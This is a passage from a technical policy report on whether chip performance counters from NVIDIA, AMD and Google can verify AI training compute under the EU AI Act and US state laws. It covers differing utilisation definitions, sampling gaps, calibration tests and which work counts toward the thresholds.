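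NVIDIA's traffic figures for NVLink exclude protocol headers (the addressing information that accompanies data), but its figures for the connection to the host include them. Its memory reading has a theoretical maximum of 100%, but in practice programs reach at most about 80%, so a reading of 80% means that the memory is near its practical limit.

The makers also differ in who controls the collection. Google's collector runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, and a tenant can stop the readings from reaching Google's monitoring service by replacing the collector's configuration. AMD's power readings are not available inside a guest virtual machine, so the auditor would have to get them from the host. AMD also allows only one profiler to run at a time, so an operator has to switch off the cluster's profiling metrics before profiling a program. This leaves a gap in the record, much as DCGM's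 pause command does.

Google's TPU-Z tool, intended for diagnosing jobs that have stopped responding, can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. It reports a fingerprint of the program running on each core, and can also describe the operation in progress, including the number format and the dimensions of the data. DCGM's metrics include nothing comparable. But the tenant's own software requests the TPU-Z readings, so an auditor would again depend on the audited party to pass them on.

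### How the definitions of utilisation differ

A utilisation percentage has a numerator, a denominator and an assumption about the clock. The makers' definitions differ in all three.

| Reading | Numerator | Denominator | What a slower clock does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's tensor activity | Cycles in which the tensor cores were active | All cycles in the sampling interval | Nothing |
| AMD's MFMA utilisation | Cycles in which the matrix units were busy | Compute-unit cycles while a program was running | Nothing |
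| AMD's MFMA FLOP rate | Matrix FLOP per second in one number format | The chip's peak for that format | Lowers the percentage if the peak assumes the maximum clock |
| Google's TensorCore utilisation | TensorCore operations performed | Operations the chip supports in the same period | Lowers the percentage if the supported number assumes the maximum clock |

AMD warns that it calculates some of its peaks from the maximum clock frequency, which may be unrealistic for some workloads. Google does not specify what clock frequency its supported number of operations is based on.

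NVIDIA's documentation happens to contain an example of how much the choice matters. DCGM comes with a load generator, a program that keeps a chosen part of the chip busy. On an A100, it reached about 253 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format while tensor activity read about 93%. The A100's peak is 108 multiprocessors × 2,048 FLOP per cycle × 1,410 MHz, or about 312 TFLOP/s. By a definition based on operations, utilisation was therefore

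253 ÷ 312 = 81%

The same job's utilization was 93% measured by cycles and 81% measured by operations. A clock speed of about 1,230 MHz would explain the whole gap, but NVIDIA does not give the speed for this example. Some active cycles may also have done less than the maximum amount of arithmetic.

The difference grows when a chip is idle part of the time. Suppose a chip runs a program for 30 seconds of a minute. The matrix unit is busy in 80% of cycles during those 30 seconds, and the clock stays at 80% of its maximum for the whole minute.

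| Definition | Calculation | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, over the whole minute | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 32% |
| Cycles, over the whole minute | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |
| Operations, while the program ran | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Cycles, while the program ran | 0.8 | 80% |

The first row matches OFU, and also Google's definition if the supported number assumes the maximum clock. The second row matches NVIDIA's tensor activity, and the fourth matches the MFMA utilisation in AMD's profiler. If the chip's peak was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it did 1.92 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that minute. An auditor who multiplied the reported percentage by the peak and by 60 seconds would get between that correct figure and 4.8 × 10¹⁶, two and a half times as much, depending on the row.

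AMD's cluster software exports `GPU_PROF_TENSOR_ACTIVE_PERCENT`, which AMD describes only as a percentage for MFMA utilisation, without saying whether idle time counts. The second company's 40% could therefore belong in either the second row or the fourth.

Google defines TensorCore utilisation in two ways. Its guide to monitoring TPUs defines it as the number of operations performed divided by the number supported, while its guide to the monitoring library defines it as the percentage of operations that are TensorCore operations. Taken literally, the second definition would give nearly 100% for a chip that did very little work, if almost all of that work was matrix multiplication. The discrepancy is probably due to loose wording, but a reporting rule would have to resolve it.

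### What sampling for 10 microseconds can miss

Google Cloud measures TensorCore utilisation for 10 microseconds in every second, and users cannot change this rate. The readings therefore cover 1/100,000 of the time, or less than a second per day.

A long average can still be accurate. Suppose the true utilisation is 40%, and each sample independently finds the unit either fully busy or idle. The average would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way after one minute, and about 0.3 points after a day.

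The calculation fails if the work repeats in time with the sampling. If each step of a training run lasts exactly one second, every sample falls at the same point in the step. If the chip is pausing to exchange data at that point, it will appear idle all day. In principle, an operator who could predict the samples could also schedule such pauses deliberately, losing almost no computing time. A counter that runs continuously avoids this problem.

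### Comparing totals instead of percentages

The regulator can avoid much of the confusion by asking for a number of operations. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion FLOP on any chip. Each maker's readings need a different conversion:

- **NVIDIA:** FLOP = tensor activity × cycles per second × seconds × peak FLOP per cycle
- **AMD:** FLOP = 512 × matrix operation count, added up over the number formats
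- **Google:** FLOP = TensorCore utilisation × peak FLOP per second × seconds

AMD's conversion is the simplest because the chip counts operations separately for each number format. The multiplication above should add 268,435,456 to the counter for its format, not counting any padding. On the other two makers' chips, the auditor has to get the number format from another source and apply the peak for that format.

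AMD's counts still have weaknesses. AMD describes its validation of the counters on these chips as preliminary and in progress. Its list has separate matrix operation counts for 8-bit integers and for 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point numbers, but none for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which developers increasingly use for training. AMD's profiler does report a rate for that format on the MI300 and later chips, but its cluster software exports totals only for 16-, 32- and 64-bit operations. A company that trained in an 8-bit format could therefore truthfully report totals that left out most of its work.

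### What existing standards fix

A common standard could in principle settle these definitions. The existing ones mostly settle how software names and transports a reading.

Google Cloud built its TPU collector on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software and machines. The collector can also send readings to Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, and NVIDIA and AMD supply readings in the Prometheus format too. A regulator could therefore display all three makers' figures on one screen, but each figure would still follow its maker's definition. OpenTelemetry's hardware conventions include a general measure of GPU utilisation as a fraction of time, which is much too coarse to show how much arithmetic a chip did.

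Redfish is a standard for managing servers through the baseboard management controller, without going through the main operating system. The Open Compute Project, in which large data-centre operators and suppliers agree on hardware designs, has built on Redfish to specify how to manage accelerators. These interfaces standardise the names and units of readings such as temperature and power, and how to request them. Makers can add their own fields, but the interfaces do not define a common count of matrix operations.

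For CPUs, the software library PAPI offers common names for events, such as the number of floating-point operations, and maps each name to the closest event available on the processor. PAPI's count can be no better than the processor's own, so a shared name would not have removed the large difference that Weaver and colleagues found between two Intel processors' floating-point counts.

Arm and RISC-V, two processor design families that many companies use, go further because they define events in the design itself. Arm gives common events a number and a description of what they count, but makes many of them optional and permits a reasonable degree of inaccuracy. RISC-V defines counts of cycles and completed instructions and leaves the events for its other counters to the chip designer. Arm's standard comes closest of all these standards to what an auditor needs, since it fixes the meaning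 of events as well as their names. But it covers only CPUs, and none of the standards sets a numerical limit on the error of a count.

### Why a common set of events is hard to agree

A GPU has a hundred or more small blocks, called multiprocessors, each with its own matrix units, whereas a TPU has a few large cores. The share of multiprocessors in use is therefore a natural measure for a GPU but has no clear meaning for a TPU. Software can select from thousands of events to count on an H100, but many of them describe parts that other makers' chips do not have.

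Makers also have commercial reasons to keep their designs secret, and a precise definition of an event can reveal how a unit works. Outsiders cannot add a missing counter themselves. Petrie and Aarne point out that accelerator designs are generally proprietary, so any change to the firmware would probably need substantial help from the chip's designers. The two authors want their own system to work with different types of accelerator because a treaty might come at short notice, when each country already has its own mix of chips.

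Counter definitions and names can vary even within one maker's products. One of AMD's counters for instructions that use a compute unit's local memory includes one type of instruction on the MI200 but excludes it on the MI300. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* maps `PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE` to a field called `TENSOR_UTIL_RATIO`, so NVIDIA has two names for tensor activity.

A change of name is harmless if the auditor has a list of both names, but a new unit with a similar name is riskier. According to Nsight Compute descriptions quoted by a user on NVIDIA's developer forum, one metric covers the "Tensor Core" pipeline and another covers a separate "Tensor" pipeline. The two pipelines execute different sets of matrix instructions, so an auditor who recorded only one metric could miss matrix work that ran through the other pipeline.

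Differences between chip makers' counters matter less for governance, which needs only a few coarse quantities. Programmers looking for a bottleneck want hundreds of events that depend on the details of the design, but a regulator mainly wants to know how much arithmetic the chips did, how much data they moved and how much energy they used. These quantities mean the same thing on every chip. AMD's current hardware counts matrix operations by format, which is good evidence that such counts are feasible.

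The reply is convincing about how much computation took place, but less so about what kind. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on patterns over time, and agreement on monthly totals would not make those patterns comparable between makers. To classify workloads, a regulator would need either the same quantities from every make of chip at short, fixed intervals, or a separate classifier for each make.

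### A minimal set and how to test it

A minimal common set might contain six counters. The standard would have to define each one and specify a calibration test, in which the auditor runs a job whose correct reading is known and compares the counter's reading with it.

| Quantity | What the definition has to settle | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations, by number format | Whether a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and whether padding counts | Multiply matrices of known size in every format the chip supports, including sizes that need padding |
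| Cycles of the matrix unit's clock | Which of the chip's clocks to use, and whether idle cycles count | Run the same job at two fixed clock speeds and check that only the time changes |
| Bytes to and from memory | Whether repeated and unnecessary reads count | Copy a block of data much larger than the chip's caches a known number of times |
| Bytes between chips | Whether protocol headers count | Send a known amount of data and compare the sender's count with the receiver's |
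| Energy | Whether it covers the chip alone or the whole board | Compare with an external meter when the chip is idle, copying data and multiplying matrices |
| Recording time | How to report pauses, resets and missing samples | Pause the collection and reset the chip on purpose, and check that the record shows both |

The set leaves out utilisation because the auditor can calculate it from the other entries, using the same formula for every maker's chips. It includes recording time because a total is hard to interpret if the counter was off for part of the month.

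The tests for matrix operations should include programs whose behavior an accurate average might hide. One program would use only the general-purpose arithmetic units, so the matrix count should stay at zero. Another would switch the matrix units on and off once a second, starting at a different moment in each run. A continuous counter would give the same total every time, while a brief sample at a fixed moment might give totals that vary widely between runs.

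Makers' own tools can help auditors check the counters. NVIDIA supplies its load generator partly so that customers can check DCGM's readings, and the generator can exercise the metrics separately. An auditor would still want independent test programs, since a maker could tune its counters to its own tests. Matrix multiplication is an easy independent test because anyone can calculate the correct number of operations from the matrix dimensions.

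Such tests can expose errors in software as well as hardware. In the forum thread *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user describes splitting one GPU into two parts and running NVIDIA's load generator. Multiprocessor activity, which by definition cannot exceed 100%, read 129% on one part and 98% on the other. The parts had 42 and 56 multiprocessors, and the two readings differ by close to the same ratio, so the software may have divided by the wrong number of multiprocessors. Dividing by too many multiprocessors instead of too few would have given a plausible figure about a quarter too low, and only a test with a known load would have revealed the error.

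The experiments described so far do not compare the counters of AI chips from different makers. Pedersen and colleagues used only NVIDIA chips, as did Rahman and Tajdari. A laboratory or public computing centre with several makes of chip could run the same set of multiplications on each and publish the counters' errors for each number format. It would have to repeat the tests for every new chip model and after any firmware update that might change how the chip counts.

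The accuracy needed depends on how the counts are used. NVIDIA's profiler was almost exact in Pedersen and colleagues' tests, so an error limit of 1% for a count of matrix operations looks achievable on at least one make of chip. For comparing two companies' monthly totals, even a 5% limit would be much better than relying on percentages that can differ by a factor of 2.5 for the same work.

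## What compute-reporting rules ask for and whether counters can supply it

An error limit of 5% would be much stricter than anything current law appears to demand. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%, and lawyers' summaries of the US state laws include a threshold but no method of measurement. Accuracy is therefore a smaller obstacle to using counters than identifying which work to count. The rules apply to a model rather than a chip, and they exclude some work that is indistinguishable from counted work at the hardware level.

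### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties.

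The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. It will base its enforcement on them, although they do not bind providers. The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. If the company with the 1,000 H100s trained at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, it would pass 10²³ FLOP in about three days and reach 10²⁵ in almost ten months.

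A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Because large training runs need planning, the Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins, when counters have nothing to measure. Counters become useful if the estimate is below the threshold, since the provider then has to monitor its actual compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

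The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, but it does not have to include readings from the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, points out that the Act also requires providers to document training time and energy consumption. The Commission can request information from providers, so it could ask for counter readings in a particular case. According to the guidelines, from 2 August 2026 it can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

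US state laws set a threshold ten times as high. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The law adds requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists published safety frameworks, risk assessments and transparency reports among the duties, but no hardware readings. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

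Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

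The Illinois audit applies only to developers that the law already covers, so using counters in it would probably not catch a developer that wrongly put its largest model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That developer would appear to have no model above the threshold and no duty to hire an auditor, so someone else would have to check the figure. The audit requirement may also change. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process that could let developers meet the state's requirements by complying with equivalent federal rules.

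Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, covered hardware as well as models. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. A company could calculate that maximum from the number of chips and their specifications, without reading any counters.

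### The formula and the hardware estimate

The Commission lets providers choose any method and describes two. The first starts from the model. For large language models that use all their weights on every token, it is the familiar six FLOP per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the approximation and 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

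The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × average utilisation

Invoices and data sheets can supply the first three factors, and counters can supply the fourth, utilisation, which is the hardest to know from outside. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%, so a wrong guess could change the result by a factor of three. The Commission assumes a value in its examples. For one model, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, it assumes 50% and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20% the result would be about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

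The guidelines do not define the fourth factor, "GPU utilisation". NVML's reading of that name shows only that some program was running, so during training it can be close to 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak arithmetic speed. A provider that put this reading into the formula would then overstate its compute about threefold. Erben and colleagues define the factor as achieved speed divided by peak speed, which OFU estimates from tensor activity and clock speed.

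Averages cause another problem when a provider uses several kinds of chip. Under the guidelines, the provider averages the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and run at 50%, while the other half have a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and run at 20%. The real average speed is 280 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the average peak of 650 by the average utilisation of 35% gives about 228, which is 19% too low. The provider can avoid this error by calculating the compute for each kind of chip separately, though it would still have to allow for the chipmakers' different definitions of utilisation.

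Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.4 in their comparison of 23 models, and by at most a factor of two in earlier work they cite. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A provider could under-report substantially without reaching that threshold, and one that wanted to deceive the regulator could falsify both figures consistently. Accurate utilisation readings would narrow the expected difference between the estimates, but they would help against deliberate deception only if the provider could not alter them.

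The study's recommendation to combine the two figures using the harmonic mean is also open to question, because this average favours the smaller number. If the estimates were 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 0.93 × 10²⁵, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be just above it.

### How the number format can decide the result

Suppose a provider trains a model on 10,000 H100s for thirty days. The average tensor activity is 35%, and the chips run at their full tensor-core clock speed throughout. In 16-bit arithmetic, the total is

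10,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU threshold. The H100 does twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, so the same reading would then mean about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above it. An error of two percentage points in tensor activity would not change either result:

| Tensor activity | Total in 16-bit arithmetic | Total in 8-bit arithmetic |
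|---|---|---|
| 33% | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 37% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Real training runs often mix formats. In this example, the total would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if just 12% of the active tensor-core cycles used 8-bit numbers and the rest used 16-bit ones. **An auditor of this run would need to know the number format more than a more precise reading of tensor activity.**

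Under the Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. An 8-bit multiplication therefore adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, even though it takes the chip half as long. Erben and colleagues support this rule because they expect precision to affect a model's capabilities only marginally when the total number of operations is the same.

If a chip runs several tasks in different number formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the shortest format. In the example, this would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By design, this figure would be too high for a provider that had used 16-bit numbers, which would give that provider a reason to prove that it had used them.

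The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, and NVIDIA's tensor activity metric also combines them. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a provider that did part of its training with integer arithmetic could argue that the metric overstates its total under EU law. The guidelines do not address this case.

The cluster in the example would take much longer to reach the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 334 days in 16-bit arithmetic or 167 days in 8-bit.

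### What a 30% margin allows

The guidelines ask for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP could meet this standard if the true value were anywhere between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore be on the wrong side of the threshold and still meet the accuracy standard. Good counter readings could reduce this uncertainty if the auditor knew the number format.

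Counters systematically overcount compute under the EU's definition because they include work that the guidelines let providers leave out. The most important example is recomputation, which adds about a third to the operations in each training step if the program repeats the whole forward pass. A provider that reported the counter's total would then overstate its compute by a quarter of the reported figure, which is within the margin. The guidelines don't mention padding, but if it added another 12% and did not count either, the excess would rise to a third of the reported figure and exceed the margin.

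In Pedersen and colleagues' 288-GPU job, the counters gave a total 39% higher than the corrected formula did. That difference is 28% of the counters' total, so a report based on the counters would just have met the Commission's standard if the corrected formula was right. A report based on the original formula, which was wrong by a factor of three, would have missed the standard by a wide margin. A provider could therefore use counters to check its formula even if it reports the formula's result.

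### Which work counts towards a model's total

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The following table compares how the guidelines treat different kinds of work with what an auditor could learn from tensor activity.

| Work | EU guidelines | What tensor activity shows |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | The amount of work, but not the model |
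| Later fine-tuning by the same provider | Counts | The amount of work, but no link to the earlier run |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Work that resembles serving customers |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | The same as for private data |
| Training models whose weights go into the final model | Counts | Apparently separate training runs |
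| Testing a finished model's abilities and safety | Need not count | Work that resembles serving customers |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something | Need not count | Work that resembles training |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one | Need not count | Work that resembles training |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not count | Extra operations within the training run |

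The EU rule includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI model has written. If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the computation for all 100. Generating them is inference, so a classifier that identified only training would leave this work out, even if it made no mistakes. The work might also run on another company's chips, for example if the provider bought access to that company's model, and readings from the provider's own chips would then miss it.

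Erben and colleagues would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that developers could reuse for other models. They argue that counting it would treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data. They acknowledge, however, that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their proposal would be easier to audit with counters, but it would let developers leave out a growing part of the computation behind their models.

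Whether a failed training run counts toward the reported compute depends on what the provider does with it afterwards. If the provider abandons the run and keeps only what it learned, it can probably leave the computation out as exploratory research. If it uses the saved weights to start the next run, the computation that produced them counts under the guidelines. The counter's total is the same in both cases, and the provider may not decide what to do with the weights until months after the run has ended.

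A company that fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for modifying a model above the EU threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company with the 1,000 H100s would take around 97 days to reach this limit at 40% of its 16-bit peak. A counter could measure the compute used for fine-tuning well, but the original developer would have to supply the training compute for its model.

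California's shorter definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick. Orrick's account mentions neither synthetic data nor failed runs, so a provider might have to report different totals for the same model in California and the EU. The provider would need a record of what each job was for so that it could attach counter readings to the jobs each law covers.

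A model's total compute also has to include the work done at every site. Suppose the provider in the example trained in 8-bit arithmetic but divided the work equally between two cloud companies. Each would record about 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, although the model's total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined provider could split its training this way to avoid detection. The chip-to-chip logs that Petrie and Aarne propose could connect the two halves, but no current chip keeps such logs.

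### What records a regulator could request

Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. To verify such an estimate, they would want utilisation logs for the whole training period, the chips' specifications and the run's MFU. They recognise that complete logs would be unwieldy, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and the set of working chips changes constantly. They therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and total running time.

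Averages would be enough to calculate total compute, but an auditor would lose most of the evidence for checking it. The auditor could not look for missing hours, compare individual chips' readings with a power meter or recognise the repeating pattern of activity in training. As a compromise, the provider could report averages and keep the detailed readings for the regulator to sample at random later. The provider would need to submit a hash of the complete record with the averages so that the regulator could detect any later edits.

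When the provider rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records could provide separate evidence of an upper limit on training compute. Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU could easily compel cloud companies to share such records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that providers could voluntarily request the records as proof of compliance. Such proof would be less convincing if the cloud company and the provider belonged to the same group.

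### How much developers disclose now

Public documents rarely contain enough information for an outsider to repeat the hardware calculation. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They used software to search each model's description, code and research paper for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for more than 40% of the models.

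NVIDIA appeared most often, with signs of its chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models. This count may overstate disclosure because the search accepted references to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as strong evidence, and a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Many popular models are small and far below the legal thresholds, so the 40% does not measure how often developers of regulated models withhold this information.

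Disclosure seems no better for closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. Ríos and colleagues report that the research organisation Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models. They add that developers disclosed the hardware in even fewer cases, since some of Epoch's entries come from other sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have public links to several chip makers, but neither discloses which chips it used to train each model.

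These figures concern only the make or type of chip. The hardware formula also requires the number of chips, training time, number format and utilisation, and a developer can name its chips without publishing any of these. Providers may give regulators more than they give the public, and the Commission must keep business secrets confidential. But a regulator that wanted to use counter readings would need much more detail than most developers now publish.
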